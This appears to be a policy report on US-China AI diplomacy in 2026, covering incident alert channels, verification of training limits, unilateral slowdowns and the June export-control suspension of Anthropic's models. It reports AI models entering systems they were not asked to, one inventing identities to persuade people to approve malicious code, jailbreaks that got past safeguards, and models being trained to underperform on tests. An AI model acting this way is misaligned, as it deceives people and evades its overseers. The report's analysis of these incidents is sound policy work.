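Kimi K3 did what its testers asked, whereas the models in the American incidents of 2026 did things nobody had asked for. In June, during internal training and evaluation, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports.

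These cases are not evidence that Chinese models are better behaved. American companies have more capable agents and may disclose more of what goes wrong.

Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is a company, so neither was likely to suspect an act of war. A Chinese ministry that found the same intruder would see skilled hacking from computers in the United States. Investigators can trace which machines took part in an intrusion, but the traces give little evidence of whether anyone intended it. During a crisis over Taiwan, the Chinese government might act before it got an explanation.

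People in both countries share this fear. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, a collection of Chinese expert opinion, one scholar warns that governments could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese officials doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint.

A quick warning could help, but only if the other government believes it. A spy agency caught inside a foreign network would also want to call the intrusion an accident, so a denial alone is weak evidence. A warning is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, because a real attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending one. It is also more convincing if the sender identifies the model, shuts it down and hands over its activity records. But a government can warn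 others only about incidents that its own companies have noticed and reported.

### Geneva, Lima and the return to talks

The United States and China first agreed to hold official talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department, and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

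In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, so the promise required little of them. It has no means of verification. It also does not cover AI that only advises, so a president with a few minutes to decide could still depend entirely on an AI system's assessment that an attack was under way.

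The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump took office. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). China's official news agency said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI".

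The session was part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Unlike the Geneva talks, this put AI before senior officials who meet often. But it also made it easier for either government to use AI safety as leverage, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Washington instead tightened those controls on 16 November. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later.

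### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The American version is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares them and adds what each side said in November.

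| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | The countries agree to establish one | The countries agree to establish one |
| Tests before release, human authority over important decisions | On the expected agenda, according to Bessent | Not listed |
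| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Humans must always be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump treats the two terms as synonyms, but researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the ordinary coding agent involved was not superintelligence.

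Neither text specifies which incidents count or what a government should do when it receives an alert. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so they did not yet have one in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

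Progress after the summit was slow. On 3 October, a week after the presidents approved the notification system, the United States was still preparing to propose it, according to the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Two days later, the governments were still developing it and also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

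At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. On the same occasion, Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

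The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to war in general. Neither government has published a text of the agreement, and the claim comes from an official who listed it among the trip's main achievements. China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, because official summaries of such meetings are selective. "Major" and "involved" are also vague enough to cover an officer who approves every target a machine suggests.

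It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. Either government could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, but by early December no public evidence confirmed that officials had held a separate working session.

There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works. By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff it. Even a working line is useful only if somebody answers, and in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

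### What a stronger agreement would need

The Cold War offers a precedent for writing the missing definitions. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 on what to use it for. Each side had to notify the other at once if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if an accidental or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. In such an incident, it also had to try to make the weapon harmless. Each side had to announce in advance any test missile that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

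A similar agreement on AI could require a warning whenever a model breaks into a computer system in the other country without being instructed to. It could name the people who would receive the warning and commit the sender to shutting down the model and preserving its records. Companies might also have to register large tests of hacking agents, just as the superpowers announced missile launches. The two governments would not need to agree on what superintelligence is, because both can recognise an intrusion.

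Limits on development would need a shared measure of capability. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A threshold based on the amount of compute is easy to state but goes out of date as methods improve. Test results are a closer guide to how dangerous a model is, but a developer can train its model to do badly on the test.

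A promise not to publish weights is the easiest to verify, because others can see when weights are published. Checking what a rival trains in private is much harder. Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind language model.

1. Governments keep track of advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can quietly collect a large number of them.
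2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
3. Developers keep a log of how they trained each large model.
4. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the developer's log explains the records on them, by repeating small parts of the training.

Inspectors do not need a large sample. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every chip used for the run. The saved records matter because inspectors cannot be everywhere and a run could finish before they arrive. The 10,000 chips in this example could have completed the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days.

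The calculation assumes that nobody can tamper with the records and that the country has declared all its chips. Both assumptions are doubtful for China, which has bought smuggled chips and now makes its own. Large clusters need a lot of electricity and cooling, so satellite images and power records could help find hidden ones. But in a few years, a site smaller than those inspectors look for might be enough to train an advanced model.

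Even good inspections do not make cheating unattractive by themselves. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and loses *L* if the other side catches it. With a chance *q* of getting caught, keeping the agreement is the better choice when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, a detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need to catch more than 90% of violations. In effect, Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is that the gain is too large for any inspection regime to deter cheating. The objection is weaker if nuclear forces would survive a rival's breakthrough, because the cheat could not dominate everyone. It is also weaker if the cheat's leaders fear losing control of what they build.

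The United States could discourage cheating by selling chips only to data centres that accept inspections and cutting off those that break the rules. This would conflict with the policy of denying China chips altogether, and the offer may be losing its appeal. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, because China wanted to build its own chips.

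Most people who favour agreements want to start small. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman says the two countries' AI talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The Chinese scholar who warned about malfunctions thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers technical exchanges on testing, crisis simulations, and a way to communicate about incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

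Amodei proposed three steps to the UN Security Council in September: first a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then systems for countries to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alert system. Starting there makes sense for two governments that distrust each other, because a warning about an accident requires no inspectors. But it also means the existing agreement doesn't limit what either country may build or release.

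Other countries may resist rules made by the United States and China. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

### Slowing down alone

A company or country could also slow down without waiting for an agreement. Anthropic is doing so with the training delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November. It wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and is continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

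The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, responded in December with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, a small fraction of the six weeks.

If one company delays and its rivals do not, most of the delay can be lost. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being the first company to reach some dangerous capability, and the next company would reach it ten days later. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the capability arrives ten days later in a third of cases and no later in the rest, an average delay of about three days. If every frontier developer waited six weeks, the capability would arrive six weeks later, which is 14 to 21 times the two to three days the forecasters estimated for Anthropic acting alone.

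For the same reason, the United States loses little of its lead from the delay, because OpenAI and Google can keep developing their models. The delay may still be worthwhile for reasons that the forecast does not measure. Anthropic's next model could be harder to steal or less likely to misbehave, and Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can pause without an incident forcing it to. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. A delay by one company can reduce the danger from its own model, but it does little to protect against what others build.

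A slowdown by all American developers would last longer but would use up the national lead. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and cuts its pace to a fraction *v* of what it was. If a share *s* of Chinese progress comes from American models, that part slows down too. China then catches up after

*L* / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *s*)) months

With a six-month lead, American companies could work at half their old pace for a year before China caught up, if Chinese progress were entirely independent. If half of that progress depended on American models, they could do so for two years. The slowdown would give them *L*/(1 − *s*) extra months to study their models, where *L* is the lead in months and *s* is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American models. That is six months in the first case and twelve in the second. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they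 lead is correct when *s* is zero and too strict when it is higher. Nobody has a reliable figure for *s*, and it would fall if Washington succeeded in stopping distillation. The formula also leaves out Beijing's reaction, since China might slow down too or take the chance to overtake.

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Shared limits would address the main weakness of Anthropic's delay, because competitors would stop at the same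 point.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better predictions lower it. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a single figure for any language model, which would suit an agreement between companies that do not want to reveal their methods.

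Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of text. Kaplan's objections would be even more serious between governments, because a state that wanted to cheat could submit a weaker model for measurement and keep its best one secret.

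Chinese companies would also have to accept the limits. If only American developers accepted them, the slowdown would be national and could not last much longer than the American lead, unless Chinese progress depended heavily on copying American work.

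## What changes when governments treat models as security goods

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. It did this by sending the company a letter, and it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic's delay to its training that November, by contrast, was voluntary.

### The order of 12 June

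Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, even inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone. It could not check users' nationality in real time and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

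| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government access to frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts approved users of Mythos 5; OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
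| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of the goods and technologies that need an export licence. It can also send a company a confidential "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular transaction immediately and without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

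The order applied to Anthropic's own staff through a rule on "deemed exports". When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could therefore need a licence to work on a model even if it never left the United States. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

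This rule existed long before AI, but Commerce had to stretch the law in several ways to apply it to Fable 5:

1. **The model has to be "technology".** A model's weights probably qualify, because someone can copy and send them. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
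2. **Using the model has to "release" that technology.** A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software was not an export.
3. **The danger has to justify a worldwide rule.** The letter relied partly on a regulation meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered British and Japanese users too.

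Commerce could argue that access amounts to a slow release because it allows distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. The same regulations let companies in the United States give foreigners compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

Rozenshtein suggests that some of the models' answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but the letter controlled the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer.

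No court had ruled on these questions when the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### The reported way round the safeguards

Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The explanation that came out later was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

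David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the researchers had essentially asked the model to read some code and repair it, which defenders do every day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the government had the Amazon report and could repeat them. If the results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered them.

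A stronger argument for the government's concern is that the two models are the same underneath, so anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Foreign intelligence services had also shown an interest. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), though critical of the order, describes an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company, then used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

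A small gap in the safeguards might be an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and found none, but it expects that someone will eventually find one. The dispute was about how serious a gap must be before the government recalls a model, and there was no agreed standard.

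It is also unclear who in the government judged the gap serious. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, a job he attributed to CAISI.

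But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently led to the order. CAISI may have reached this view only after 12 June, in which case Commerce acted before it tested the safeguards.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about much of this on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asks whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. It also asks whether Commerce skipped an interagency and public notice process that the export control law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

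### The terms of the reversal

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to work with it (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but wrongly blocks more ordinary programming requests too.

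Lutnick's final letter reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret. Other developers cannot tell from this settlement what would get their own models recalled.

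Anthropic has proposed a standard for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure. A company should not be the only judge of its own product, but a published scale would at least give officials and developers specific criteria to debate.

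### Reactions abroad

The order came just before the G7 leaders met in France. European politicians had long worried that Washington could use a "kill switch" to cut Europe off from American technology, and *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the order as confirming that fear. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the United States would struggle to find a more trusted partner than Europe. The European Union had been preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

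Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports similar alarm in Britain and Canada. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the order barred British citizens from using it. According to Fortune (2026), European businesses were unsettled that a foreign government could, without warning or appeal, switch off a system they used every day.

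Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order treated all foreigners alike and the shutdown cut off Americans too. But a hospital or bank that loses a system overnight suffers the same disruption whatever the motive. Foreign defenders also waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored it to some American organisations but was still discussing access for its international partners.

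In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, relates the order to earlier US controls. Overly tight controls on satellites, night-vision equipment and encryption led buyers to turn to other suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, while controls that are too loose let adversaries get the technology. Reinsch thinks neither approach works, and the only alternative he offers is for the United States to innovate faster.

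For AI, the obvious alternative is a Chinese open-weight model, which has no kill switch. The order therefore worked against the administration's 2025 Action Plan, which aimed to get allies to build on American AI. It is unknown how much business American suppliers lost as a result. The European reactions are statements from the first days, and calling for "technological sovereignty" is far easier than replacing an American supplier.

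### The executive order and its unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the executive order on early government access to frontier models. The order seemed to rule out anything like the letter. Besides the 30-day access period, it lets developers and officials jointly choose which trusted partners get a model next. It also states that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

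Those words limit only what one section of the White House order authorises, and a later section leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Commerce could therefore require a licence under a different law without breaking the order. But companies had reason to read the order as a promise that they would not need permission.

OpenAI responded within two weeks by launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to about 20 partners that the government had approved. The Next Web (2026) calls this the first launch of a US frontier model under a government-managed access list. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news". The administration cleared a general release on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

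In July Kessler made a fairly plain threat, telling Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Officials have shown that they can delay a release, but the delays so far have been short compared with the American lead over China, which is several months. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days, and OpenAI's broader launch was delayed by about 12 days.

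The administration finished its testing framework in August but has not published it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November the White House declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

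The tests may have to stay classified, but publishing the rules on which models qualify, how long a review lasts and what a company can do if it disagrees would help an attacker very little.

Leaving out open models also limits what the framework can achieve. The government has the most influence over closed American models, which their owners can already switch off, and the least over Chinese models that anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. If Chinese developers publish equally capable models some months later, reviewing American models gives defenders only those months to prepare.

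### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

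These appointments show that AI policy has moved towards the security agencies, though not entirely. The director of national intelligence oversees the country's spy agencies, while the FTC protects consumers and enforces competition law. Trump also said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A president can create a task force by announcement, but only Congress can give it new legal powers, so its influence depends on how its members use the powers their agencies already have.

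### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government had already used a security power against Anthropic in February 2026. The company wanted to prevent the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When they could not agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the Pentagon designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for companies under the influence of Beijing or Moscow. The former CIA director Michael Hayden and several retired officers called the designation "a category error".

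A federal judge found that the government's action was probably illegal retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* The administration was still defending the designation in court late in the summer.

This history made many people suspect that the June order was further punishment. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence against it, since the government had no such quarrel with OpenAI. Punishment and security concerns may both have played a part. Outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered because Commerce has published neither its evidence nor its standard.

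The dispute also conflicts with the administration's own goals, because excluding a leading American developer makes it harder to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced models. In his national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump told agencies to provide that access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Speed, secret intelligence and power over firms

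Speed is the best reason to use security powers. Fable 5 reached the public on a Tuesday and was unavailable by Friday night. In the months it takes to write an ordinary regulation, an attacker with a working jailbreak could break into thousands of networks. No American law let an agency suspend an unsafe model, so officials who wanted to act quickly had to use a law written for another purpose.

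Security officials may also know things that developers don't. The NSA can see which software flaws foreign spies already exploit and which they are still looking for, so it can judge better than a company whether a model would help them. It cannot publish what it knows without revealing its sources. This argument is sound in principle, but there is little sign that it applied in June, when the known trigger was a private company's report of flaws that Anthropic says were minor and already known.

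The third advantage is power over firms. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused when the government asked it to act, but a letter backed by criminal penalties worked within hours. A voluntary scheme cannot compel a developer that declines to take part. Competition makes refusal tempting, because a company that waits for a test may lose customers to one that does not.

### Secrecy, weak review and a poor fit

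Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Nobody outside the government could test its reasoning in June, and foreign customers had no chance to say how the order would harm them. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangements the public might never find out if it had.

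Courts provide little protection because most rules on judicial review do not cover export controls and lawsuits are slow. The government withdrew its order after 18 days, and few cases reach a judgment in that time.

Export control is also poorly suited to the danger, because it can restrict foreigners but a jailbreak works equally well for an American. As written, the June order would have let a criminal in Ohio keep using Fable 5 while barring a security engineer at a hospital in Toronto. It became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

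*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* compares the order with American attempts to control encryption in the 1990s, which failed because officials could not contain published mathematics. The comparison fits open-weight models well but Fable 5 poorly, because Fable 5's weights were on servers that Anthropic could control, and the order took effect the same evening. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, the control was futile for that reason instead.

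Most of these harms come from how long the order lasted and how little the government explained, rather than from how quickly it acted. An emergency can justify acting before anyone has reviewed the evidence, but it does not justify withholding the reasons for 18 days or keeping the terms of the settlement secret afterwards.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments and companies use the language of national security to block safety rules, although many of those rules would make their countries more secure. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which each country drops safeguards for fear that the other will get ahead, and both end up more exposed. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier complaint that security powers give officials too much control.

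In Abiri's view, the sacrifice makes strategic sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. **Speed produces a lasting lead.** He replies that AI capabilities spread within months. The evidence from 2026 supports him on each individual ability, but China has stayed several months behind for years, so the lead as a whole has lasted better than he suggests.
2. **Rules slow innovation badly.** He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites research which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Car emissions are a distant comparison. The June shutdown may be better evidence, since it shows how disruptive the absence of clear rules can be.
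3. **Winning the race without safeguards makes a country safer.** He objects that the same safeguards protect against cyberattacks and disinformation now, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody controls. For example, requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA is a safety rule, but it also denies a terrorist the materials for a pathogen.

The second assumption is especially weak for testing before release. If every new model spends a month in government tests, customers get each one a month later, but the delays do not add up, because the developer can train the next model during the tests. A country with a six-month lead would still have that lead inside its laboratories.

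Abiri's account describes American policy in 2025 well. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that China would win without it, but it did not become law. At a summit in Paris, Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry.

In 2026, however, fear about security led to more oversight. Trump had promised on his first day to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the strongest models. The models' hacking ability prompted this change after years of warnings about AI safety had failed to. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked.

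This counts strongly against the claim that security language always weakens regulation. But the new oversight differs from what Abiri wants. It focuses on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift away from AI safety, such as making models follow human values. It also gives officials discretion instead of setting rules that bind everyone, including the government. The Pentagon dispute is much closer to Abiri's thesis, because the government used a security power against a company that wanted to keep two limits on how its model was used.

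A law could keep the speed of the June order and remove many of its faults. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for restricting a model. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, if it came with third-party testing and protection against political favouritism. The same Commerce bureau can publish a numerical threshold that applies to every company, as it did in November in its rule on renting chips abroad. Hacking ability is harder to measure than computing power, but the NSA already has to set a threshold for its classified tests.
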